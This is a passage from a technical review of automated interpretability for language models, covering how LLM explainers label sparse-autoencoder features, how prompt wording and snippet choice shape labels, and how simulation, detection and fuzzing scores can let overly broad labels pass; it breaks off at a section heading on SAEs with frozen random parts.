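Fuzzing scores, like the detection scores in the previous section, rose little when Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer more examples. The median was 0.73 for ten examples, 0.74 for 20, 0.76 for 40 and 0.75 for 60. Features with poor labels gained slightly more than the rest. Between ten and 40 examples, the 25th-percentile detection score rose from 0.58 to 0.63, while the 75th-percentile score rose from 0.82 to 0.85.

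Puri and colleagues also found small gains from using more examples. They measured clarity, which is high when new texts written from a label activate the feature more strongly than ordinary texts do. Going from five examples to 50 raised average clarity from 0.56 to 0.60 for SAE features and from 0.63 to 0.69 for neurons. They drew all the examples from the 1,000 sentences, out of nearly 89 million, that activated each feature most strongly. This kept a few extreme sentences from dominating the sample, but even 50 examples covered only the feature's behavior near its maximum.

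Extra examples are most useful when a feature has a second, rarer pattern. If 5% of its activating texts follow that pattern, a random draw of ten texts misses it 60% of the time, a draw of 40 misses it 13%, and a draw of 60 misses it 5%. But a draw of 40 contains only two such texts on average, and the explainer may treat them as exceptions, especially if its prompt allows it to leave out uninformative examples.

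Chance also affects which examples the explainer reads. Van der Ben and colleagues drew five sets of ten from each feature's top 100 snippets and wrote a label from each set. On a similarity measure where identical labels score 1, labels for the same feature averaged 0.89 in the smaller of two models, compared with 0.94 for deliberate paraphrases. The simulation scores were far less stable, and their average over all features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws. For one feature, the five labels were nearly identical, but their scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The researchers conclude that the instability in scores comes from the test texts rather than from changes in the labels.

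That conclusion is convincing for the one feature but less so in general. The similarity measure has a narrow range in practice, since even labels written from different corpora averaged 0.84. A small change in wording, such as "belt" instead of "under someone's belt", might barely affect the score but still make a correct label wrong.

The same experiment shows roughly how much scores can vary by chance. Average detection scores varied by about 0.02 between draws, which is as large as the whole detection advantage that Paulo and colleagues found for wider samples. Their test used 200 texts per feature instead of 20, so chance should have affected it less. Their fuzzing advantage of 0.03 to 0.04 is also harder to attribute to chance, because average fuzzing scores varied by only about 0.01 between draws. Wider samples probably do improve scores, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

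### What short snippets hide

A snippet of 32 tokens contains about 25 English words. If a feature fires when a name appears for the second time in a document, the snippet may show only the second appearance. The explainer will receive many snippets containing names and may well label the feature "names". The score may not reveal the error, because the scorer also receives short snippets, which don't show whether a name appeared earlier in the document.

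Paulo and colleagues found that modest changes in snippet length made no significant difference to the scores, and they believe 32 tokens are enough for most features. They expect their process to do badly on features that depend on longer stretches of text. Longer snippets would require either fewer examples or a more capable and expensive explainer.

Their counts suggest that such features are not rare. When they fed text to the subject model in blocks of 256 tokens, 15% of the features in the large SAE never fired. With blocks of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never fired. Some of the 10% that fired only with the longer blocks may have done so by chance, but many probably need more than 256 tokens of earlier text. An explainer that reads 32 tokens would see at most an eighth of that text.

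The position of the activating token also matters. GPT-style models compute a token's activations from that token and the text before it, so later tokens can't affect them. Paulo and colleagues allow the activating token to fall anywhere in the snippet. If it comes third, the snippet contains two earlier tokens that might have caused the activation and 29 later ones that could not have, and the explainer may find a pattern in the later ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* avoids this by showing only the activating token and up to 32 tokens before it.

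Puri and colleagues split their corpus into single sentences before running the subject model. This makes the examples tidy, but it removes the context for any feature that depends on an earlier sentence. If such a feature still fires, something else triggered it, and the explainer will describe that instead.

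## How the prompt changes the label

To prompt an explainer, researchers lay out a feature's chosen examples as text and specify what kind of answer to write. Neuronpedia shows two labels for the same feature of Llama 3.1 8B. One is "sentences that explain the purpose of a document". The other is 29 words long and describes text that introduces, explains or guides, often before educational content or between sections of a tutorial. Different language models wrote the two labels from different prompts, so we can't tell from this pair which change made the labels differ. In experiments that changed one thing at a time, the layout of the examples made a large difference only with a weak explainer.

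### Lists of values and marked text

OpenAI's original prompt lists each token with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Most later prompts keep the sentence whole and mark the active tokens. A snippet from the prompt of Paulo and colleagues would look like this in each layout.

| Layout | What the explainer reads |
|---|---|
| List of tokens and values, one pair per line | and 0, he 0, was 0, over 5, the 6, moon 9, to 0, find 0 |
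| Marked text | `and he was <<over the moon>> to find` |

The list gives the neuron's activation on every token, but it breaks up the sentence and is mostly zeros. Lee and colleagues suspected that this made the list hard to follow, so they compared it with four shorter layouts on neurons from GPT-2 XL. They graded the labels by simulation, which measures the correlation between predicted and real activations, and also rated them out of 5 themselves.

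| What the explainer reads | Tokens per prompt | Simulation, GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 labels | Rating, GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 2,338 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 3.5 / 4.4 |
| Plain text, then a list of active tokens | 959 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 4.3 / 4.4 |
| Text with active tokens in brackets | 886 | 0.19 / 0.17 | 4.1 / 4.3 |
| Brackets and a list | 1,032 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 4.2 / 4.4 |
| Brackets and a list with values | 1,360 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 3.8 / 4.3 |

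With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, every shorter layout did better than the original. The last of these contains the same information as the original, so the original's layout itself must have hurt GPT-3.5's performance. With GPT-4, the differences were not statistically significant.

Simulation scores and ratings can't show whether a label is true, so Lee and colleagues used 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns that OpenAI had built around a known answer. The layouts with a list of active tokens produced labels slightly closer to the answer for both explainers, but the gains were only borderline significant because there were so few puzzles.

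With the best layout, GPT-3.5's labels had a higher average simulation score than GPT-4's (0.21 versus 0.17), although the researchers rated GPT-4's labels slightly higher. This result is hard to interpret because the two explainers labelled different samples of neurons, and the scorer was a version of GPT-3.5, which may have worked better with labels from a similar model.

Cost was a good reason to prefer the shorter layouts in 2023. Labelling 1,000 neurons in all five layouts cost about $200 with GPT-4.

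### What current tools use

Prompts now commonly mark the active tokens in the text. Paulo and colleagues put double angle brackets around these tokens and list their activation values after each example. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the explainer highlighted text from both the strongest activations and a random sample, and its prompt specifies a label of two to six words.

The original list prompt is also still in use. Neuronpedia shows two labels for one GPT-2 neuron that were generated with it. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5 wrote about mentions of a specific NBA player, repeated numerals and patterns like ASCII art. Neither label has a score. GPT-5's label is less tidy, which could mean that it is closer to a mixed set of examples or that it describes a few examples too literally.

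Neuronpedia has also developed its own prompts. In May 2025 it changed the list prompt to get shorter labels without padding such as "phrases related to", according to the page for its *np_token-act-pair-logits*. A month later, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a prompt built mainly around short lists. According to the settings for Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits*, the explainer receives the token at each peak, 24 tokens around it, the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most, and a separate list of the tokens right after the peaks.

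Lin gives an example where the old prompt produced a label mixing locations, political words and code, while the new one produced "cities". The new label is much easier to read and correctly describes the output tokens that the feature promotes. But the old label may have fairly described the texts that activate the feature, and Lin reports no scores for either label. Lin acknowledges that the new prompt may miss subtle patterns in longer texts, though no clear case had turned up by then.

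Some newer prompts make it easier for the explainer to be cautious. *SAE Interprets MoE* asks for a confidence rating, with "low" for weak or contradictory evidence. But the same prompt tells the explainer to isolate "the single common thread that explains every activation", which assumes one exists. The documentation for Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, describes another option in *Automated Interpretability*. This option adds texts that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, so that the explainer is less likely to name something both groups share.

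### Instructions that favour a tidy label

Paulo and colleagues publish their full prompt. Each instruction has a sensible purpose, but several could encourage the explainer to write a neater label than the examples support. This is an inference from the wording, because the researchers did not test the effect of removing each instruction.

The prompt lets the explainer leave out uninformative examples, so that one odd snippet doesn't spoil a good label. But the explainer also selects which examples count as uninformative, and it is likely to select those that don't fit its first label. If 32 of 40 examples fit a theme, the label can describe the theme without mentioning the other eight. Allowing eight exceptions in 40 also lets many more vague descriptions fit by chance, as the earlier calculation showed.

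Other instructions ask for a concise interpretation and forbid lists of possible ones. An explainer that finds two unrelated patterns therefore has to drop one or look for a phrase that covers both. It also has no natural place to record that it was undecided between two readings. Because the answer must end with a line giving the interpretation, even a very uncertain explainer will usually finish with something that looks like a finding.

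Explainers don't always follow the prompt's instructions. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents*, checked 50 labels from Delphi and found one that used 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges. They summarised the same pattern as temporal information in formal event announcements.

The worked example in the prompt may matter more than the rules. It has three snippets, with the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked as active. In the version for step-by-step reasoning, a sample answer starts with the observation that the marked words are all parts of common idioms and the surrounding words have nothing in common. A check for missed patterns then adds that the texts all convey positive sentiment, and the final label is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment."

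Three cheerful snippets are very little evidence that the feature responds only to positive idioms. If half of all texts sounded positive, three random ones would all sound positive one time in eight. If the feature actually responded to idioms in general, the label would then wrongly exclude "kicked the bucket". The sample answer shows how to add a condition on a second look, but not how to remove a condition or test it against other texts.

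The sample answer also wrongly describes activations as highest for the more common idioms, in the first and third snippets. The idiom in the second snippet has the highest average activation, at 6.8, compared with 6.7 for the first and 6.5 for the third, and its peak of 8 equals the third's. An explainer that imitates this answer could learn to give a plausible reason without checking it against the values.

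Paulo and colleagues left the step-by-step reasoning out of their main experiments. But the label about positive sentiment seems to come after the snippets in both versions of the prompt, so it probably still gave the explainer an example of a good answer.

A few labels on Neuronpedia contain the explainer's reasoning by mistake, and they show how the prompt's rules can enter into that reasoning. In one entry, the feature's peak tokens include "site", "for", "aid", "giving", an equals sign and a full stop. The word "identifying" comes right after only two of the eight tokens in the explainer's final list, but the explainer describes this pattern as dominant. It repeats the requirements that the label be specific and avoid the word "tokens", lists several candidates and ends with "identifying words".

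A similar accident appears among the recent labels for Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, a prompt that specifies 3 to 20 words and no lists of tokens. The explainer's output describes the tokens as diverse, proposes ideas such as "Entity + Specification", rejects one as too abstract and continues searching until the text breaks off. It never mentions the option of answering that the tokens have nothing in common. Another feature on the same page is labeled "Mistborn, Stature, blowers", which breaks the rule against lists but shows readers that the explainer found no theme. These are isolated accidents with one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and written reasoning may not reflect what determined the label.

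### How much the scores change

Paulo and colleagues measured the effects of two larger changes to the prompt and of changing who writes the label. The table gives the median scores for fuzzing, detection and embedding. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels in the first three rows.

| Labels | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation values in the prompt | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
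| Without activation values | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| By Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| By Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| By people | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Leaving out the activation values lowered the median by 0.01 at most. The changes in detection are smaller than the spread of about 0.03 that van der Ben and colleagues found between corpora with their smaller subject model. Step-by-step reasoning made labelling much slower without improving any of the three medians, and the embedding score fell by 0.03. A year earlier, EleutherAI had similarly found that extra information and reasoning led explainers to "overthink" and write vague labels. EleutherAI suggested that the explainer's size, or the compression used to run it, might be the cause, so the result may not hold for current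 models.

Labels from the 8B explainer scored 0.04 lower than the 70B explainer's for detection and 0.06 lower for fuzzing. Explainers larger than 70B improved the scores very little, although Paulo and colleagues had not adapted their prompt to Claude and think its labels might have improved if they had.

People's labels had a median simulation score of 0.36, compared with 0.30 for Claude's and 0.29 for Llama 70B's. People's labels may have contained information that helped predict activations token by token but that the other three scores did not reflect.

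### Why the wording can change more than the score

Paulo and colleagues report the spread of scores under each prompt but not how each feature's score changed, so gains on some features could have cancelled losses on others.

The test texts also limit which errors a score can reveal. Suppose a feature fires only on idioms in positive text, but its label is "common idioms". On a test with 100 activating and 100 random non-activating texts, the label matches all the activating ones and causes a mistake only when a non-activating text contains an idiom. If one in 50 non-activating texts contained one, the label would lead to about two mistakes and score 0.99, almost the same as a perfect label.

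If the feature instead fires on idioms regardless of sentiment, the label with "positive sentiment" is wrong. Suppose that 30 of the 100 activating texts aren't positive. A scorer that applies the label strictly will reject those 30, giving a score of 0.85. A lenient scorer that accepts any idiom will give the label a perfect score, even though the false condition will still mislead a person who reads it.

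Rewording a label can also change its score, even if the meaning stays the same. Van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased labels and calculated the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. In their two subject models, the share was 0.82 and 0.93 for detection but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. With GPT-4o mini as the explainer instead of Gemini Flash, it was 0.75 and 0.85 for detection and 0.30 and 0.13 for fuzzing, though the fuzzing estimates are very uncertain. A small change in one feature's fuzzing score is therefore poor evidence that a new prompt improved its label.

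The scores of labels written by people also depend on the instructions. Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability experts label 27 features after testing their own inputs and changing the features' values. The experts had to cover edge cases, set clear boundaries and mention effects on the model's output. Their labels averaged 58% for detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, people's labels had matched the standard explainer's.

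Delphi labeled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", and this label scored 97.5%. The expert's label also included "thus far" and "to date", and it scored 59%. Delphi's high score implies that nearly all the activating test texts contained "so far", so the expert's label covered them too. Random non-activating texts would rarely contain the two extra phrases, so the expert's low score probably reflects the scorer's trouble with a more complicated label rather than a mistake by the expert.

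## How labels are scored, and which errors the scores let through

Researchers can't read a million labels, so they rely on scores to decide which ones to trust. All the common scores measure how well a scorer's predictions from the label match the recorded activations on a set of test texts. A mistake in the label lowers the score only if it makes the predictions worse on those texts, and the usual tests contain few texts that would expose an overly broad label.

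### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the scorer reads the label and predicts the feature's activation on every token of each test text. The score is the correlation between the real activations aᵢ and the predicted ones sᵢ, over all the tokens in the test together:

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

where ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real values, and a useless label scores about 0. Only the proportions matter, so a scorer that predicts every activation at half its real strength still gets 1. Bills and colleagues computed each label's score on ten texts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random.

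In detection, the scorer reads whole texts with nothing marked and answers 1 or 0 for each, depending on whether it expects the feature to fire anywhere in the text. Paulo and colleagues show it five texts at a time, and test each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. The score is the share of correct answers. If the two groups differ in size, researchers use balanced accuracy, which gives them equal weight:

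Balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of non-activating texts rejected)

Fuzzing has the same yes-or-no format, but some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens fit the label. In half or more of the texts, the marked tokens are the ones where the feature fired. For the rest, EleutherAI originally marked the wrong tokens in activating texts, so a scorer that relied only on topic would fail. Its scorer could not pick out these texts, and EleutherAI suspected the task was too hard. Neuronpedia's stored tests and the current version of Delphi instead mark tokens in non-activating texts. This makes the task easier because the topic usually doesn't fit the label either.

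Detection and fuzzing became popular partly because they are cheap. The table gives the cost of scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B, using 100 texts per feature.

| Score | What the scorer predicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | whether the feature fires in a text | $588 |
| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens are the right ones | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | the activation on each token | $3,600 |
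| Simulation, one token at a time | the activation on each token | $18,700 |

With any of these methods, the scorer has to decide how literally to take the label. The worked example in Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt is inconsistent about this. Its label covers American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", but the sample answer accepts a text about tackles and guards and rejects one about a defensive end. If a scorer learns from this example to accept near misses, its scores will hide small errors in a label's scope.

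### How a half-wrong label can score perfectly

Huang and colleagues give an example of an error that simulation will nearly always miss. A neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". If a tester collects equal numbers of texts containing each year, the neuron fires on half of them, so the label's precision is 0.5.

The simulation test has only ten texts. The five top texts all contain "2000", because the researchers chose them for their high activations. Only the five random texts could contain "2001", and if 0.1% of the corpus does, the chance that at least one of the five does is

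1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

In the other 99.5% of tests, the scorer has no opportunity to make the mistake, so the label can get a perfect score. The test would need about 700 random texts for an even chance of including "2001", and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

Even a test that includes "2001" may not lower the score much. Suppose each text has 64 tokens, the neuron fires equally strongly on one token in each of the five top texts, and one random text contains "2001". The scorer predicts six activations, and five are real. The correlation is still 0.91, well above the 0.8 that OpenAI treated as a high score. Huang and colleagues audited real labels above that threshold and found an average precision of 0.64, which suggests that the problem is common.

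The error comes from the choice of texts, not from correlation itself. If activations are either on or off and the feature is rare, the correlation on a large random sample is close to √(precision × recall). The label in the example would then score about 0.71, and a label with a precision of 0.1 and full recall would score about 0.32. But a rare feature would usually not activate in any of ten random texts, so the correlation would be undefined. Researchers add the top texts because scoring a large enough random sample would take a lot of compute.

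*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) measured the effect of this shortcut on neurons and similar units in vision and language models. The test took a suitable label for each unit, added false matches at random until the label covered twice as many inputs, and checked whether its score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation score fell by that much for 99.9% of units when inputs were sampled uniformly, but for only 60% when the sample was 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones.

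### Balanced tests and rare features

Detection usually includes many more non-activating texts than simulation does, which gives a broad label more chances to fail. But a test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts is very different from ordinary text, where most SAE features fire less than 0.1% of the time.

Suppose a label matches 90% of the texts that activate a feature and wrongly matches 5% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (90% + 95%) = 92.5%, well above the typical median of about 75%. If the feature fires on 0.1% of ordinary texts, it would fire on 1,000 in a million. The label would match 900 of those, along with 49,950 of the other 999,000. The label's precision would be 900 ÷ 50,850, or about 1.8%.

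| Share of texts that activate the feature | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 92.5% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 92.5% | 15.4% |
| 0.1% | 92.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.01% | 92.5% | 0.2% |

How much this matters depends on what people use the label for. When the feature fires, the label fits the text 90% of the time, which helps someone who wants to know what kind of text caused it. But anyone who expects the feature to fire whenever a text matches the label will be wrong 98% of the time. Some of the false matches could be the scorer's mistakes, in which case the label is better than the calculation implies.

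Researchers could work out the precision from a balanced test and the feature's known firing rate, but 100 non-activating texts are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the label matched 90 of the 100 activating texts and none of the others, its estimated precision would be 100%. A single false match would reduce the estimate to about 8%.

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measures that work better for rare features, such as the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). In the example above, F1 would be only about 3.5%. When they doubled the number of matches, F1 fell noticeably for 99.8% of units, but balanced accuracy did so for only 54%. False matches barely lower balanced accuracy when a feature is rare. If a perfect label for a feature that fires on 0.1% of inputs gains as many false matches as true ones, its balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 0.9995, while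 its F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

### Why random texts are easy to reject

Many overly broad labels, such as "common idioms" in the previous section, would wrongly match far fewer than 5% of random texts. The label "the word 'stop'" had a precision of only 10% in the earlier example, but it will still score about 0.995 if "stop" appears in 1% of texts.

Random texts differ from the activating ones in almost every way, including subject and vocabulary, so a scorer can reject them using any description that is roughly in the right area. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random texts can't show whether a feature fires on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts, because the word will rarely appear in them. Testing this requires hard negatives such as "the bus stop", which some newer methods deliberately look for.

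### Clues to the answer in the test itself

A scorer could also do well without using the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features. Neuronpedia had cut each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the strongest activation was almost always in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that did the original scoring had read the labels and averaged 0.838.

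The first figure is uncertain because Neuronpedia did not store the marks, and Chen had to reconstruct them from what was probably the right version of the code. If the software had placed the marks in non-activating texts completely at random, the rule would have scored 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer have been clear. A second rule used only the number of marks, so it did not depend on their positions, and it scored 0.969. The software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in non-activating texts and 1.9 in activating ones.

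The original scorers may not have used either clue. They were usually right in the few texts where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer. But their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting marks worked well, so Chen leaves open whether they used the number of marks.

Using OpenAI's simulation tests, Chen calculated what a predictor would score on 400 neurons if it knew each text's average activation but not which tokens caused it. This predictor averaged 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. No real scorer would have this information, but the comparison shows how much of a simulation score can come from telling the top texts apart from the random ones. A label that gives the right topic but the wrong tokens can score higher because of this.

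Chen tested whether labels still helped without the position clue by cutting new texts at random points and scoring them with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Its average simulation score over 49 features was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Most of the 0.331 came from predicting the right tokens within a text. These scores ranked the features in a similar order to scores on Neuronpedia's original snippets (rank correlation 0.73). The clues therefore make a score of 0.84 hard to interpret by itself, but Chen found no proof that they distort comparisons between features.

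Chen also found that the current version of Delphi uses the same random seed to draw examples for the explainer and for the test, so ten of the 50 activating test texts for every feature were also among the explainer's examples. A label that fits only the explainer's examples will still match those ten.

### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels with several methods and calculated Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two methods rank the labels in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They also compared the scores for 81 labels with people's ratings.

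| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.73 | | |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | |
| People's ratings | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Fuzzing scores agree fairly well with both detection and simulation scores, perhaps because fuzzing uses yes-or-no answers, like detection, and focuses on tokens, like simulation. Detection and simulation scores agree much less with each other, and some labels do well on one test and badly on another.

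One such label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. It scored 0.9 for fuzzing but 0.43 for detection, which is worse than guessing. The feature fires on phrases like "is needed" and "is technically correct". The scorer recognised these words as linking verbs when they were marked, but without the marks it rejected many of the activating texts and accepted other sentences containing "is" that did not activate the feature. The label's vagueness was visible in random texts because many of them contained the common word "is". The same fault would be much less likely to show up in a label about a rare word.

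Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could easily recognise a marked web address, but in simulation it had to guess, without help from the label, which parts of the address activated the feature.

Some of the disagreement between scoring methods is probably noise. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new examples for the same features, lasting differences between features explained almost none of the variation in simulation scores. These differences explained 18% and 7% of the variation in detection scores for the two subject models, and 35% and 16% for fuzzing. A method that ranks the same features differently each time can't agree closely with any other method. Paulo and colleagues used more test texts, so their scores should be steadier.

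Even if detection and fuzzing scores agreed closely, the labels could still be wrong, because both methods rely on random non-activating texts and can fail to catch the same overly broad labels. Human ratings don't solve this problem. Raters judged how well each label related to particular texts, on a scale from "not related" to "describes the activation of the tokens", with no option for a label that also describes many texts that don't activate the feature.

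### Explainers and scorers with the same habits

Many researchers have followed Bills and colleagues in using one model both to write labels and to score them. If the model tends to read too much into examples, the same tendency might lead it to give the resulting label a high score.

The scoring method limits this risk because the scorer makes predictions that the researchers check against real activations, rather than rating the label itself. Kim and colleagues, who used Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and as one of three explainers, give a similar defence. Random labels score about 0.51 for detection, so a label doesn't pass just because it sounds sensible.

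The available comparisons show little sign that scorers favour their own labels. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 70B as the scorer, and its own labels scored no higher for detection than those written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or by people. Using Claude as the scorer instead lowered the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.72 and left the median fuzzing score at 0.76. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, and it gave similar average detection scores to its own labels and GPT-4o mini's.

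These averages cover all labels, but a shared habit would matter most for the wrong ones. Different models may also have the same habits because they learned from much of the same text. Kim and colleagues make this point about agreement between explainers, which is why they also look at the scores. Yet more than half of the noisy features in their reference set passed scoring. Shared habits could have contributed to that, but so could the easy test texts, and the study can't separate the two.

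Shared habits could also affect how the scorer reads an ambiguous label. Suppose an explainer writes "terms of movement" for a feature that fires only on words for returning. The scorer might guess the narrower meaning and predict well, while a person would expect the feature to fire on movement words in general. At the extreme, a label could be a code that only language models understand. According to *Automated Interpretability*, OpenAI checked for this by asking people to compare labels, and people preferred the labels with higher scores. That makes a code unlikely in general, but it doesn't rule out smaller differences in how people and models read a label.

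The risk is greater when the scorer compares labels with each other and never sees activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained an explainer and had a language model judge its answers against existing machine-written labels. In a sample of 100 answers that the judge scored zero, the paper attributed 43.5% to poor existing labels, 11% to the judge, and only 27% to clear mistakes by the explainer. This kind of scoring rewards an answer that repeats a wrong label and may give a correct answer zero. The paper checked only the zeros, so we don't know how often the explainer was rewarded for repeating a mistake.

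A direct test would give two models a set of labels that people had found wrong, some written by each model, and count how often each model gave its own mistakes a high score. None of these studies ran such a test. Having two models test each other's labels, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, guards against biases specific to one model but not against those both share. The danger is probably greatest when researchers train an explainer to raise its score, as they did for some of the labels Puri and colleagues examined.

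### One label for many features

All three scores compare a label with one feature at a time, so they can't show whether it would fit many other features equally well, which McCann argues is a separate fault. In the collection of 722 expert-labelled features described earlier, 82% shared their label with at least one other feature, and the 101 labelled "plural nouns" came from two models and 18 layers.

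McCann measures the uncertainty that remains after someone reads a label as

Σ (n ÷ N) × log₂ n

where N is the number of features, n is the number that share a particular label, and the sum runs over all the labels. If every label were unique, the result would be zero. For this collection it is 2.85 bits, out of the 9.5 bits needed to pick one feature from 722. The labels therefore supply about 70% of the information needed to identify a feature.

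If two features have the same label and fire on the same test texts, they get the same detection score. But many features that share a label probably don't fire on the same texts. According to the expert's notes, some of the "plural nouns" features fire in algebra, others in scientific writing or code, and others in several languages. For a feature that fires only on plurals in algebra, "plural nouns" is too broad, and a test that included plurals from other subjects would show this. Only features that fire on nearly the same texts would still be impossible to tell apart.

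McCann proposes testing whether a label helps the scorer distinguish texts that activate one feature from texts that activate a similar one. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, this would take roughly 32 times as many calls to the scorer as detection. Another proposal, which needs less compute, divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label. This seems too harsh, because a correct label's score would fall from 0.95 to 0.009 if 101 features shared it.

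The collection may not be typical, since its most common labels are mostly about grammar, such as "singular subjects" and "promotes plural verbs". Some of the repetition may also be accurate, because a model can represent the same concept in several layers. McCann makes the untested prediction that machine-written labels overlap at least as much, reasoning that choosing labels by their scores favours general phrases that suit many features.

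## What happens when random features are labelled

A high score for a feature's label means little unless labels for meaningless features score lower. To check this, researchers label features that can't reflect anything the subject model learned, and grade those labels in the usual way. They can randomise the labels, the SAE, the subject model or its input, and the results depend heavily on which they randomise.

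### Shuffled labels and random SAEs

The simplest control pairs real features with real labels at random. Paulo and colleagues used this method to make the random labels mentioned earlier, which had a median score of 0.51. A quarter of these labels still scored above 0.57 for fuzzing, so a label with that score may have nothing to do with its feature.

They also built an untrained SAE with 131,072 random directions, keeping only the 50 features with the highest values active on each token. Its labels had median scores of 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained SAE. On fuzzing, three-quarters of the random SAE's labels scored below 0.60, while three-quarters of the trained SAE's labels scored above 0.67.

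The scores pass this test easily, but ordinary neurons do not always pass it. For Llama 3.1 8B, counting only the 32 most active neurons on each token, the median scores were 0.55 and 0.53. These are no better than the random SAE's scores, although that SAE used a different subject model, Gemma 2 9B.

### Trained SAEs on random networks

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs normally, but on models that had learned little or nothing. They started from five models in the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each.

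- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Fully randomised:** they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals.
- **Randomised except for embeddings:** they kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output, and randomised everything else.
- **Step 0:** the model as it was before training began.
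- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with a fresh random vector for each token every time it appeared, so the input carried no information about the text.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer. Their main measure, a version of the fuzzing score, was the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

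The trained and randomised versions of the largest model had overlapping scores, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, so the difference seems to shrink as models grow.

The paper also lists randomly chosen features of the 6.9-billion-parameter model with their scores. The table averages over 16 features for each version, two from each of eight layers. Token spread is the entropy of a feature's activations across tokens, and is zero if the feature fires on only one token.

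| Version of the model | Average fuzzing score | Average token spread |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Fully randomised | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Randomised except for embeddings | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Noise control | 0.49 | 0.54 |

With only 16 features per version, the gap between 0.85 and 0.87 means nothing. The differences in token spread are much larger.

### Why features of a random network are easy to label

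Most features of the randomised models activate on a single token. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* made this point about the paper's sampled features. The commenter accepted the results as valid but attributed them partly to the labelling process. Bricken and colleagues had also found many single-token features in their random model, for words such as "span", "file" and "nature".

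Such features can exist without any learning because each token always enters the network as the same vector. Suppose that the input x is a sum of a few directions out of a large set, so that x ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and nearly all the entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx ≈ (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are still active. An SAE trained on the output can therefore find a direction for "vegetables", just as one trained on the input could. A real network is more complicated than one matrix, but random networks preserved this kind of structure in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, and may even have strengthened it.

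One fully randomised model has a feature that fires on "vegetables". Its label includes the word and a note that it often relates to food and health, and scores 0.96. Another label, for a feature that fires on the ampersand, scores 1.00. Both labels are essentially correct, but the features show only that the network can still distinguish between tokens.

A trained model's features can be harder to label because they are less trivial. In the last two layers of the printed sample, the four features from the trained model have an average score of 0.71, while the eight from the two randomised models average 0.90. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models fire on a wider variety of tokens, which doesn't happen in the randomised ones. A network that has learned nothing can therefore get a higher average score than a trained one.

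### SAEs with frozen random parts

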